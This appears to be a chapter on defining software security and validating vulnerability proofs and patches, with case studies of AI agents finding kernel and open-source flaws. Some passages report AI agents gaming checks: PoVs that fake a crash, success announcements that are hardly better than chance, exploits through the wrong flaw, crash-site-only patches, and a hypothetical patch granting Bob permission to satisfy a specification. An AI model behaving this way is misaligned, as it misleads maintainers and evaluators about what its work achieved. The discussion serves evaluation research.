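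- Anyone with a file open for reading or writing has a clearance at least as high as the file's classification.
- A subject's current level is at least as high as the classification of any file it is reading, no higher than that of any file it is appending to, and equal to that of any file it is writing.
- The access matrix permits every current access.

The second condition stops an untrusted program from reading a secret file while writing to an unclassified one. (The model exempts certain trusted subjects from it.)

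Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem is, in essence, that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every step preserves the three conditions. McLean showed in 1985 that the theorem is not evidence that the definition of security is a good one, although some people took it that way. He changed the second condition so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, then proved the corresponding theorem for the new definition. The theorem is just induction, which works for any set of states one chooses to call secure.

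Two years later, McLean described System Z in *Reasoning About Security Models*. The system has only one kind of step. When anyone requests any access to any file, it lowers every subject and every file to the lowest level, adds the permission to the matrix and opens the file. If someone with no clearance asks to read a top-secret file, the reader and the file end up at the same level, and the matrix permits the access. The new state and every later one meet all three conditions, although everyone can now read everything.

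An agent could "repair" the document server in the same way. Its patch would make the export code add Bob to the permission table if he is missing, and then send the PDF. Every reply would contain only text that the table lets its recipient read, so the patched server would satisfy the specification as written.

McLean concluded that an adequate definition must restrict transitions as well as states. In his version, a step that opens a file may not also change levels or permissions. A step that changes someone's level may not do anything else, and must not leave them with an open file that their new level forbids. Only a file's owner may change its permissions. System Z breaks the first of these rules immediately, and so would the bad patch. McLean admitted that his rules were still too lax about changing levels. Someone could close a secret file, move to a lower level and write down what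 they remembered.

In *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988), Bell replied that the model had never been presented as capturing everything people mean by security. Anyone who wanted to exclude System Z could add a rule called tranquility. The strong form of the rule forbids any change to security levels, while the weak form allows changes only when someone authorised to make them explicitly asks for them.

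Bell also argued that System Z's step is sometimes what the designer wants. He imagined a portable computer for soldiers near the front line. If the enemy is about to capture them, the machine overwrites every file and then marks everything unclassified. Overwriting a file is an ordinary write, which the model does not represent in detail, so the model shows only a mass downgrade. Bell wrote that many accredited systems had such a function.

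Bell's example supports McLean's practical point as much as Bell's own. The same transition is disastrous in one system and required in another, so a test of states alone can't distinguish the two cases, and Bell too would exclude the bad one by restricting transitions. His objection is stronger against McLean's claim that every definition based on states must fail, because a state can contain a record of the past. If the permission table recorded who made each entry, the document server's owner could require every reader to have a grant from the document's owner. The bad patch would violate this invariant unless it also forged the record.

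A restriction on how subjects change level can satisfy the Basic Security Theorem and still be insecure. Sandhu's *System Z* compares two rules that satisfy the theorem. Under the first, a subject's level can only rise, up to the user's clearance, and the subject loses the right to write to anything below its new level. Under the second, a subject's level can only fall, and the subject loses the right to read anything above its new level. Sandhu describes the first as intuitively secure, but the second as insecure because a program that has moved down may still have secrets in its memory, cache or registers.

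### The machine the programmer wanted

In these models, a state is a table of permissions and levels, but the state of a running program includes the contents of its memory, most of which could take values that match no sensible table. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* offers a way to define the unauthorised states of a running program.

Dullien starts with the machine that the programmer wanted, which he calls the intended finite-state machine. For every state and input, it specifies the next state and the output. By definition it has no bugs. The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, and so writes a program that makes the computer imitate the intended machine. In this view, all software is an emulator, and a software bug is a mistake in the emulation.

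His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of nonzero 32-bit numbers, each pair a password and a secret. If a user sends a pair with a new password, the server stores it, or outputs 0 if it is full. If the password matches a stored one, the server outputs the stored secret and deletes that pair. If either number sent is zero, it outputs 0. The intended machine has one state for every possible set of stored pairs.

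The server should reveal a secret only to someone who knows or guesses its password. Dullien makes this precise with a game. The attacker chooses a strategy, possibly at random, and then the defender draws a password p and a secret s at random. The attacker sends the server some number of inputs, n_setup, before the defender stores the pair, and a further n_exploit inputs afterwards. The server meets its security goal if, for every strategy,

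P(s appears in the server's output) ≤ (n_setup + n_exploit) / 2³²

There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible 32-bit numbers. An attacker who sends a million inputs may therefore succeed with a probability of at most about 1 in 4,300.

Dividing the server's states into authorised and unauthorised ones cannot express this goal, because the goal allows a lucky guess, which leaves the server in the same state as a visit from the secret's rightful owner. The bound applies to many runs together, like a limit on the mean response time over all runs. One successful attack therefore does not strictly refute the goal, although success within ten tries would be strong evidence against it.

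### Sane, transitory and weird states

Dullien uses two mappings to compare the intended machine with the real computer. The instantiation mapping takes each intended state to the set of computer states that can represent it, which may be large. For example, the intended machine stores an unordered set of pairs, but a program might keep them in an array with 5,000 slots. Two given pairs can occupy those slots in 5,000 × 4,999 ways, so about 25 million arrangements of the array represent the same intended state.

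The abstraction mapping goes the other way, from a computer state to the intended state it represents. It is partial, because many computer states do not represent any intended state. The two mappings divide the computer's states into three groups.

Sane states represent an intended state. Transitory states occur in the middle of an intended step. For example, to store a password and its secret, the program writes the password first and the secret two instructions later, so the memory briefly contains a password without its proper secret. Such a state counts as transitory only if the program is certain to reach the correct next state before it outputs anything, whatever the attacker sends. All other states are weird.

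A programming mistake, a hardware fault or a corrupted copy of the program can put a computer into a weird state. The program usually can't detect this, so it keeps carrying out steps designed for sane states, which typically turn one weird state into another. The attacker chooses the inputs that trigger these steps, so the inputs work like instructions for a computer that nobody designed. Dullien calls this computer a weird machine. To exploit it, an attacker brings the program into a suitable sane state, moves it into a weird one, and then sends inputs that cause it to violate a security property.

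Entering a weird state is not in itself a violation. Dullien shows this with two versions of the password server and an attacker who can pause the program once and flip any single bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

One version stores its pairs in a linked list. Each record occupies three neighbouring memory cells, which contain a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attack goes as follows:

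1. The attacker stores and retrieves a few pairs until one of the attacker's own records is directly in front of the defender's.
2. The attacker flips a bit in the address that leads to this record, so that the program starts reading one cell too late. It now mistakes the attacker's secret for a password, the address after it for a secret, and the defender's password for the address of the next record.
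3. The attacker sends the mistaken "password", which is a number the attacker chose. The program finds a match, prints the "secret" and marks the record as free. To do so, it overwrites the record's last cell with the address of another free record. That cell contained the defender's password, and it now contains 12.
4. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

The other version uses a plain array. Flipping a bit in a stored password or secret usually gives another sane state, which doesn't help the attacker find the defender's secret. Flipping a bit in an empty slot gives a weird but harmless state. Dullien (2016) explains in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* that the server may answer one extra password with 0, or it may treat the slot as empty and later overwrite it. Assuming that the array version meets the guessing bound when nobody tampers with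 memory, Dullien argues that a bit flip helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra inputs, which would add about 2 in a million to the probability of success.

This difference can arise even if neither version contains a programming error. Dullien therefore distinguishes correctness from resistance to exploitation. Software is correct if it can never reach a weird state on its own, and it resists exploitation if every weird state that a given attacker can reach is harmless.

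*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) points out that an implementation can behave in ways the intended machine does not allow without entering a weird state. Dullien's definition of an exploit does not cover such cases, so the 2019 paper proposes a broader one based on behaviour.

The export flaw is close to this case. Before and after Bob's request, the server's memory represents a normal situation in which Bob is logged in and not waiting for anything. Only the reply is wrong. Whether a state in between counts as weird depends on how detailed the description of the intended machine is. A sanitizer cannot catch Bob's export, and it may also stop a program over a harmless weird state.

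### The verdict depends on the attacker and on the intention

Dullien's result for the array version holds only for the attacker he chose, who can't change registers. His program listing shows that an attacker who could change them could get the defender's secret. Suppose the attacker has stored two pairs and the defender's pair comes next in the array, so that the attacker's second secret is in cell 9 and the defender's is in cell 11. The attacker sends the password for the second pair. The program finds it and puts the number 9 in a register, ready to fetch the secret. If the attacker now flips one bit of the register, changing 9 (1001 in binary) to 11 (1011), the program prints the defender's secret.

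The array version is secure against one attacker and insecure against a slightly stronger one, even though the code and the security goal are the same. Both attackers can exploit the linked-list version, but the attack would not work for someone who can only send inputs. Anyone claiming that either version is secure has to specify the attacker.

The intended machine is usually harder to specify than the attacker. Dullien argues that one cannot define a software flaw without considering what a bug-free version would have been, but he observes that programmers often work from a highly incomplete specification or none at all. He could state exactly what his password server should do because it does very little and he had invented it as an example.

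McLean suspected that no single definition of security would suit every system. He suggested that the various concepts of security might share only a family resemblance, and that researchers should work out the relevant one for each application. This would give each system a better definition, but somebody would have to write it. Machine-checked proofs also depend on somebody writing a description of what the program should do. They can show that the program matches the description, but not that the description is what the owner wanted.

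If the missing description is derived from the code, it may reproduce the code's flaws. *Automated Attack Synthesis by Extracting Finite State Machines from Protocol Specification Documents* (2022) notes that tools for finding attacks on network protocols rely on state machines that experts write by hand, and mentions reports that some experts derived these machines from the code because the specifications did not contain them. A state machine derived faithfully from the document server's code would let any user export any document, as the code does, so comparing the two would reveal no flaw.

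## Checks that decide whether a vulnerability is real

Nobody can list every unauthorised state of a large program. An agent that suspects a vulnerability therefore runs its PoV under a check that recognises some of those states, or a symptom that often comes with them. The check misses a vulnerability if it reports nothing when the PoV breaks the owner's policy, and it raises a false alarm if it reports behaviour that the policy allows.

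### Crashes, sanitizers and limits

The simplest check is whether the program crashes, which requires only the program and the PoV. A crash means that the operating system stopped the program, for instance because it tried to use memory that did not belong to it. Many memory errors don't cause a crash. The bytes just past the end of a buffer usually belong to the same program, so a program that reads them may keep running with the wrong data.

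Some crashes are not caused by a flaw in the program. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of PoVs that AI systems wrote for known vulnerabilities, found some that corrupted a pointer themselves, with a comment about simulating the vulnerability. These crashed on every version of the program, including those without the flaw. Even a genuine crash may not matter. If Bob can only crash a PDF viewer on his own laptop, he harms nobody else, but if he can crash the shared document server, Alice loses her service.

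Sanitizers catch many errors that don't crash a program. AddressSanitizer, for example, surrounds each buffer with forbidden memory and stops the program if it accesses that memory. It can miss an access that skips past the forbidden memory and lands in another valid buffer. Other sanitizers check for undefined behaviour, meaning operations for which the C and C++ standards prescribe no result, such as overflowing a signed integer. The result may be harmless, so such a report is weaker evidence of a vulnerability than a report of a write outside a buffer. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel, sorts findings into several kinds of crash and sanitizer report because no single signal covers all its targets.

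Like the deadlines discussed earlier, a time or memory limit flags legitimate work if it is set too low. If it is set high, Bob could tie up the server with a thousand requests that each stay just under the limit, and the check would miss them.

None of these checks reacts when Bob exports document 17.

### How common such flaws are

Flaws that never cause a crash may well be the majority. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes NOVA, an AI system built by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In two months, NOVA analysed 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 1,121 of these, or 8.0%, were in categories that suit fuzzers: 557 memory or calculation errors and 564 resource-management or denial-of-service flaws. The other 92% included missing permission checks, code injection and requests for files outside the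 folder users are meant to access.

NOVA writes a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for each candidate and replays it in a clean environment. The replay shows that the PoV works reliably. For a missing permission check, someone or something must also decide whether the policy forbids the result.

Outsiders cannot verify Unit 42's figures. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, Unit 42 named no affected project, published no CVE identifiers (the standard public labels for vulnerabilities), and did not say when it had reported any of the flaws to maintainers. More than half of the findings (7,973) also come from only the 82 projects in four of the six language groups.

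The 8% figure also depends on the choice of projects. Only 39 of them were written in C or C++, where Zou found that memory and resource flaws dominate, so scanning more C code would probably have given a higher share. But the figure would have to be far too low for crashes and sanitizers to cover most of what NOVA found.

*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, compared twelve systems that adjust their tests based on feedback and found that only two had checks designed for security. One used assertions and sanitizer reports, and the other used formal patterns for known types of vulnerability. The remaining ten relied on general signals, such as crashes or whether a test had reached new code.

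### Writing the forbidden event down

An assertion is a condition that someone writes into a program or test, and a hit means the condition was false. On the document server, the owner could assert "never leak" at the point where every reply leaves the server. Bob's export violates this assertion immediately, but the leak through the search box does not.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes a systematic way to build such checks for a benchmark of business-logic flaws. Each specification names a principal, a protected object, a condition and an effect. For the export flaw, these would be Bob, document 17, an entry in the permission table, and the document's text in a reply. The benchmark's developers then run a known PoV to find where the effect can be observed, which may be in a reply, a change in stored data or an event outside the program. They hide the check from the agent and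 confirm that it triggers when the attack runs on the vulnerable version, but not before the attack or on the patched version.

The condition can also come from a project's documentation. *PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. One contract's documentation sets a fee of 0.0025 ether for a certain type of loan, but the contract charged 25 wei, a hundred-trillionth of that. The PoV takes out a loan and asserts that the borrower paid the wrong fee. Nothing crashes, so the smaller fee can be identified as an error only by comparing it with the documentation.

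An assertion is much less trustworthy if the agent writes it to judge its own work. *From Runnable to Verifiable* examined 30 cases in which a script could print that it had triggered the vulnerability. To check whether the signal was real, the researchers reran the script on a patched version, where a real signal should disappear.

| | Real signal | Signal not specific to the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
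| Script announced success | 6 | 11 |
| Script did not announce success | 4 | 9 |

Only 6 of the scripts' 17 announcements were right. Since 10 of the 30 cases were real, 17 random announcements would have been right about 17 × 10/30 ≈ 5.7 times, so the scripts' announcements were hardly better than chance, though the sample is small. One script wrongly treated an error that the program had caught and handled as proof of a vulnerability. Another made a program run an attacker's code through the Log4j flaw of 2021, but its check missed this because it looked for a marker file that did not exist.

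### Judging an exploit by its effect

A check can require the agent to do something that only a successful attacker could do, rather than rely on the agent's account. *Antiproof* (2026) does this with a random secret. To test for unauthorised reading, the check puts the secret in a protected file and accepts the exploit only if the agent returns it. To test for unauthorised writing, the check gives the agent the secret and accepts the exploit only if the secret appears in a new file.

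This method suits the document server well. The tester puts a long random string in document 17, gives the agent Bob's password and asks it for the string. The agent can get the string through the export path but has practically no chance of guessing it. The tester only has to specify which string Bob must not obtain, not how an attack might work.

A check can still miss real vulnerabilities. *Antiproof* has another test for protected parts of a web service, in which a proxy releases the secret if a request arrives without authentication. That test would miss Bob's export, because Bob has logged in and lacks only permission for this document. Checking replies for the random string in document 17 would miss the leak through the search box, because the search box's replies never contain the string.

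Unauthorised writes need a different check from unauthorised reads. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) points out that comparing the server's replies can expose forbidden reads but cannot establish whether a forbidden write occurred. For example, a server might respond to a forbidden delete request with an error message but delete the document anyway. The study's checks therefore inspect the database directly.

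A check on effects can produce very few false alarms. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities that coding agents introduce, reports an audit of 100 hits, 20 from each of five types of flaw. The auditors repeated every attack by hand on a fresh copy of the system and confirmed all 100. If the sample is representative, a false-alarm rate above about 3% is unlikely. The audit covered only hits, so it can't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities the check missed.

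A check can only confirm vulnerabilities that produce the effect it tests for. Some smart-contract tools accept an exploit only if the attacker ends up with more money. A profit is hard to fake, but requiring one excludes flaws that let an attacker harm others without profiting. According to *SmartPoC* (2025), about 80% of real smart-contract vulnerabilities are logic errors, for which profit alone is often an insufficient test.

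Finally, a check that looks only for an exploit's effect can pass when the agent produced that effect some other way. *Patches as Correctness Oracles in Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, a blog post by PoCo developer vivi365, discusses a tool that looks for an unwanted change to an object shared by a whole JavaScript program. An agent can make that change directly, without using the vulnerable code. The tester can prevent some of these false passes by restricting the agent to what the threat model allows an attacker. In *Antiproof*, the agent can reach the target only over the network. On the document server, the agent should have Bob's account but no access to the disk.

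### Comparing with a patched version

PoCo's developers used a check that needs no definition of the forbidden event. A PoV counts as correct if it succeeds on the vulnerable program and fails once the program has a reference patch that the project's own developers have accepted. In effect, the people who wrote the patch have already decided which behaviour is unauthorised, and the check tests whether the PoV depends on the behaviour they removed.

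Andersson and colleagues applied this to 23 real smart contract vulnerabilities, with three AI models. The agent received an auditor's description of each flaw but not the patch. It produced working test code in 50 runs, and 32 of the resulting PoVs passed the patch check. The other 18 would have counted as successes if the researchers had checked only that the code compiled and its assertions held.

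The result depends on the quality of the patch. If a patch also reorganises other code, an invalid PoV may fail on the patched version for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability. The developers therefore accepted only small patches that did nothing except fix the vulnerability, and excluded one flaw whose only available patch added 1,630 lines and deleted 1,800. They also ignored failures caused by the PoV no longer compiling. If a patch is incomplete, a correct PoV may still succeed on the patched version and be wrongly rejected.

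A PoV can also reach the patched code without breaking any security goal. Suppose the reference patch for the document server adds a permission lookup to the export path. A PoV that asserts "this export involves no permission lookup" would succeed before the patch and fail after it, even if Alice were exporting her own document. PoCo's developers looked for errors like this by comparing PoVs with any that human auditors had written, and vivi365 reports that they found no such errors.

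The biggest limitation of this check is that it needs a reference patch, which a newly discovered vulnerability doesn't have. Evaluators can use it to score agents on old flaws, but an agent can't use it to confirm that a new flaw is real.

### Review by models and people

A reviewer can read the code, the suspected flaw and the PoV, and apply knowledge that automatic checks lack. Models now do much of this work. InfoQ (2026) quotes Salvatore Sanfilippo, creator of the Redis database, as saying that when a model cannot reproduce a finding, it often discards it before anyone looks at it.

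Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, uses both people and AI agents as reviewers. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes Mandiant's harness, the software that organises the agents' work. One agent maps the code and writes a threat model, which a person reviews before the search begins. Other agents find where outside input enters the program, collect related code such as permission checks, and propose possible flaws. Several agents then assess each proposal, using settings that make their reasoning more varied, and another agent sorts the proposals into confirmed, disproven and rejected.

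Mandiant's consultants reproduce every finding the agents confirm. They run the PoV, look for any protection the agents overlooked, and discard the finding if it does not hold up. Mandiant says this process yielded more than 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days during one investigation of stolen company code.

The two human steps catch different mistakes. For the document server, the person who reviews the threat model can say whether employees may read each other's documents, which testing can't reveal. The consultant who reproduces the export might discover that another server in front of the document server already blocks Bob's request. But the consultant reproduces only flaws that the agents have confirmed, so if the agents wrongly disprove the export flaw, the consultant won't test it.

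### OpenAI's kernel search

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran agents over the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For its headline result, it used a very strict standard, counting a flaw only if an agent had built an exploit that gave an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine. This is about as clear an unauthorised state as one could choose, and a test can determine whether the user has reached it.

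Help Net Security, quoting OpenAI's post, reports in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) that the agents selected about 7% of the kernel's code and searched it in 12 hours. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* also reports how many of the reproduced flaws could potentially give root access.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
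| Candidate flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced with a PoV | 1,724 |
| Reproduced flaws that might give root access | 1,238 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

Even this check was wrong about some findings. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was assigned. The kernel was vulnerable in all 20 cases, but a patch for the assigned flaw would not have stopped the exploit. OpenAI added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw, and its researchers review every exploit before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

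There is more outside evidence for OpenAI's Linux kernel findings than for NOVA's. By the end of the ten-day scan and analysis, 61 of the root-access flaws had patches in the main Linux code, another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were going through public reporting and discussion. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* does remark that OpenAI's post reads like marketing for an unreleased model.

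The strict standard left out many flaws that may be real. The agents could not reproduce 584 candidates. Punto Informatico calls these false positives, but the Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞* (2026), reports that most required special permissions, unusual conditions or precise timing between simultaneous operations. Only 3.1% came from the model assuming something impossible. That is about 18 candidates if the percentage refers to the 584, as TechRadar takes it to, or about 72 if it refers to all 2,308. A threat model about ordinary users may exclude flaws that need special permissions, but it still covers those that need precise timing.

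Among the reproduced flaws, 313 could leak information. The agents wrote working PoVs for 291 of these, but the total of 948 does not include them. At least 173 more flaws fell into neither category. Some of those might let a user crash the machine, which would be serious on a shared server.

Requiring an exploit also makes the verdict depend on the attacker's skill. In July, OpenAI ran a similar search with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited 166 distinct flaws. The October run exploited more than five times as many, even though developers had spent the three months since then hardening the kernel. The July agents may have missed many flaws, but any they found and failed to exploit would not have counted, even if they were real.

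*ExploitGym* tested whether agents could exploit a vulnerability when given an input that already triggered it. Across 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. A rule that accepted only flaws the agent could exploit would have rejected the flaws in more than four-fifths of these tasks, even with the better model. Some may have been impossible to exploit with the protections switched on, and newer models would probably do better.

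IT之家 reports that developing exploits for the strict check cost about $776,000 of the $1.21 million spent on model usage. OpenAI's researchers learned from this check which of their thousands of candidates most urgently needed a maintainer's attention.

### Why false alarms belong in the goal

An agent could report every vulnerability by flagging every line of code, or avoid all false alarms by reporting nothing. Its goal therefore has to weigh the benefit of a real report against the burden of a false one, most of which falls on the maintainer who has to investigate it.

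Suppose a finding is real with probability p, a real report brings a benefit B, and a false one costs C. Sending the report is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

If a maintainer has time to investigate every report, and a false one wastes two hours while a real one is worth 18 hours of their time, the agent should send anything that is more than 10% likely to be real. But a volunteer with four hours a week can investigate only two reports at two hours each, so a third may displace a more important one even if it is probably real. OpenAI sent its most serious findings first, as the Linux community had suggested.

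At this scale, even a small error rate produces many false reports. InfoQ reports that Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers who tested Mythos Preview, deliberately withheld from maintainers several hundred kernel crashes that he had not had time to validate. Lynch, a blogger who had done similar work with Claude Opus 4.6, put his false-positive rate below 20%. If 20% of OpenAI's 2,308 candidates were false and each took two hours to dismiss, maintainers would lose about 920 hours, roughly half a working year for one person.

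Reproducing a finding removes many false alarms, but not those that come from misunderstanding the policy. If every employee may read every document, Bob's PoV will work every time, but the report will be wrong. Further reports about document 18 will be wrong for the same reason until somebody writes the policy into the threat model.

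## What a correct patch must satisfy

A working PoV shows that one input breaks a security goal, but a patch has to deal with every other input as well. A correct patch meets three conditions, which match Wheeler's requirements for a fix:

1. No attacker covered by the threat model can still use the flaw to bring the program into the unauthorised state.
2. The program still does everything its owner intends.
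3. The patch adds no new vulnerability.

For the document server, the obvious patch adds the missing permission lookup to the export path. The first condition is then the safety property "never leak", applied to exports. It doesn't cover the search box, which leaks through a different flaw that this patch isn't meant to fix.

The second condition has a safety part (Alice must never get the wrong PDF) and a liveness part (she must eventually get the right one). A patch that removes the export feature fails only the liveness part.

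The third condition is that the new server must meet every security goal, of any kind, that the old one met. Suppose the new lookup opens a database connection and forgets to close it after refusing a request. Bob can then keep requesting document 17 until the server runs out of connections and Alice's requests go unanswered. The patch has stopped the information leak but created a way to deny service, which a test that sends a single forbidden request would not detect.

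### Which behaviour may change

Owners rarely have a full description of what they intend their program to do, so the old program is often the best substitute. But a correct patch must change some of the program's behaviour. For example, the old server sends Bob document 17, which the patched server must refuse to do.

Let D be the set of requests that the server should treat differently after the patch, where a "request" includes the permission table at that moment. For the export flaw, D contains every export request from a user without permission. A specification of the patch is then:

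new(x) = old(x) for every x outside D

new(x) = "refused" for every x in D

The flaw remains if D contains only Bob's request for document 17, and the export feature disappears if D contains all exports. The boundary of D has to come from the owner's policy, since the old export code treats permitted and forbidden requests alike.

### Specifications that relate two versions

*Patch Specifications via Product Programs* (Cadar, Schemmel and Sharma, 2023) proposes that developers specify what a patch changes, without having to specify the whole program. The method merges the old and new versions into one "product program" that contains the variables of both. It resembles self-composition, but combines two versions of a program instead of two copies of the same version.

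Their first example is a function for computing Fibonacci numbers that wrongly starts 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. The patch makes it start 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. Almost every output changes, so a demand for equal outputs would be useless, but the developer knows that the patch should shift the sequence by one place. For n ≥ 2, this gives

new(n) = old(n − 1)

In the product program, each variable from the old version gets the suffix "_prev", the steps of the two versions alternate, and the program ends by asserting this equation. A fuzzer can then search for an input that makes the assertion fail. So can a symbolic execution tool, which computes inputs that follow particular paths through the code.

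Cadar and colleagues also tried the method on real patches to standard Unix tools. One patch to ls, which lists files, was a refactoring, intended to reorganise the code without changing its behaviour. Their specification required the old and new versions to compute the same file path. Two testing tools found inputs that violated it, exposing a bug that had reached an official release before a user reported it.

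After the researchers applied the developers' correction, the tools still found differences. For one input, the old version produced "/x//a" and the corrected one "/x/a". The researchers believed this difference was harmless in ls, so requiring exactly equal results was too strict even for a refactoring. They suggested a comparison that treats different spellings of the same path as equal.

A patch to expr, which evaluates expressions, is closer to a typical security repair. It added an error for integers that are too large or too small. The specification required the new version to produce the same integer as the old one unless it reported that error. This exposed a mistake with negative numbers. But a version that reported an error for every number would also satisfy the specification. Excluding that version would require stating exactly when the error is allowed. Cadar and colleagues left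 this out because it would have meant repeating the patch's own logic.

When the paper appeared, no one had shown that product programs work on large codebases. The researchers built small test drivers by hand. An automatic tool would have to match loops that run a different number of times in each version, and stop the two versions from interfering with each other's input and output.

### Deriving a patch from a safety property

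Senx, a repair tool by Huang and colleagues, relies on safety properties written by a person. Each property applies to a whole class of vulnerability in any program. For example, one property might be that a program never writes past the end of a buffer. Given one input that triggers a vulnerability, Senx detects which property the input violates and generates a patch that enforces it.

To do this, Senx must find the variables that the property depends on and a place in the code where it can evaluate them all. If calling the program's own code to compute a value would have side effects, Senx writes new code for the calculation. It also tries to keep its checks out of loops, where they would slow the program down. Its patches fixed 32 of 42 real vulnerabilities from 11 applications.

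Unlike a PoV, a general property covers inputs that nobody has tried. But it only describes what must not happen. When a program is about to write past a buffer, the right response might be to enlarge the buffer, shorten the data or reject the request, and the property permits all three. It also doesn't help with the document server, whose permission rules are specific to it.

### PHP: stopping the crash by rejecting a valid call

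The PHP function range() builds a list of values between two limits. PHP.Watch's *range Function* lists strings, integers and floating-point numbers as valid limits. According to PHP.Watch, PHP 8.3.3 fixed a crash in the call range(9.9, '0'). PHP should convert the string '0' to a number and count down from 9.9 in steps of 1, which gives ten numbers ending at about 0.9.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains the bug. The function gives each argument a type code: 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If at least one code is 6 or more, the function may have to produce characters, as in range('A', 'E'). It must first identify mixed calls and send them to the branch that handles numbers. The old version identified them by checking whether the two codes added up to less than 12.

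For a floating-point number and an ordinary string, the codes add up to 5 + 6 = 11, and the test works. The crash requires a sum of 5 + 7 = 12. Apparently range() also gives code 7 to one-digit strings, which can stand for either a number or a character. The call therefore failed the test for mixed arguments, and PHP tried to read 9.9 as a string.

The developers replaced the sum with a direct test of whether either code is below 6. Since 5 is below 6, the call now goes to the code for numbers and returns the right list. An automatic repair tool left the faulty sum in place and added a check, just before PHP reads the strings, that raises an error unless both arguments are strings. A property like "never read a value as a string unless it is one" would permit this patch.

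Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests. They differ on the developer's test, which the maintainers added with their fix. It runs range(9.9, '0') and compares the result with the ten expected numbers. With the tool's patch, the result is an error message.

The developers' test and the changelog for this bug both use '0' as the second limit, so the call that crashed PHP was valid and should have returned a result. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the same bug but gives the crashing call as range(9.9, []), with an empty array as the second limit. An error would be the right response to that call, because range() rejects arrays under the rules PHP adopted in version 8.3, set out in *PHP RFC* (Banyard, 2023).

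Judging by the published code, the tool's patch doesn't reject any call that used to work. Its new checks only affect calls in which PHP would otherwise have treated a non-string value as a string. Comparing the patched program with the old one on every input the old one handled properly would therefore reveal no problem, so the second condition has to cover everything the owner intends the program to do, including calls the old program never answered.

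### mruby: guarding the crash site

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the fault and the crash are in different parts of mruby, a small implementation of the language Ruby. mruby's compiler translates a script into simple instructions, and its virtual machine executes them. If a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each in its own register, but it packs 15 or more into an array in one register. The virtual machine counts the arguments to decide which arrangement to expect.

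The vulnerability, CVE-2022-1276, arises when a script assigns to part of an object and gives 13 ordinary arguments and a keyword argument (one passed by name). The assigned value also counts as an argument, so there are 15 in total and the compiler should pack them into an array. The compiler correctly sets its limit to 13 ordinary arguments, but a later line compares the number of ordinary arguments with a fixed 14 instead of that limit, so the compiler doesn't pack them. The virtual machine then treats the first argument as an array and reads memory out of bounds.

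The official fix corrects the comparison in the compiler, which OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* places in the function gen_assignment. But the public description of the flaw, in OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), names the virtual machine function where the bad read happens, and the sanitizer report also points there. Anyone who starts from either one will look first in the virtual machine, although the error is in the compiler.

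An AI agent added a check at that point to confirm that the value is an array before the virtual machine unpacks it. The PoV no longer causes a crash, but the patch has two defects. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments without the new check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read. Also, if the first argument is itself an array, the check passes and the virtual machine unpacks that array as though it were the whole argument list. For example, a script that passes 15 arguments, starting with the array [1, 2], would run with only the arguments 1 and 2.

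In Dullien's terms, the faulty instructions put mruby into a weird state before the virtual machine reads any arguments. The agent's patch blocks one path from that state to a crash, while the official fix stops the program from entering the state.

### The ladder of checks

Evaluators use a series of checks, each of which catches some bad patches that the earlier ones miss. For each check, the last column of this table gives a bad patch for the document server that could pass that check and all those above it.

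| Check | Question | Bad patch that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the program still compile? | Changes only a comment |
| PoV | Does the known attack still work? | Refuses Bob document 17 and nothing else |
| Several PoVs | Do related attacks still work? | Removes the export feature |
| Regression tests | Does the behaviour covered by old tests still work? | Lets only a document's owner export it |
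| Output on harmless inputs | Does the program give the same results as a trusted version? | Leaves a database connection open after each refusal |
| Developer's tests | Does the program behave near the flaw as its maintainers intended? | The same patch, unless a test sends many forbidden requests |

Even some of the simple checks need care. Le and colleagues run each PoV ten times because some flaws depend on timing and don't appear in every run.

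Shen and colleagues generate extra PoVs with a fuzzer that follows the path of the original attack up to some branch in the code and then departs. In ten minutes, this produced a median of 33 new PoVs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for ordinary fuzzing, which spreads its effort over the whole program.

They then run every generated input on the vulnerable program and on a version with a trusted reference patch. Inputs that trigger the reported crash only in the vulnerable program become PoVs. Inputs that cause no sanitizer error in either version count as harmless, and the agent's version must give the same output on them as the reference version does. The researchers run the reference version three times and discard any input whose output varies.

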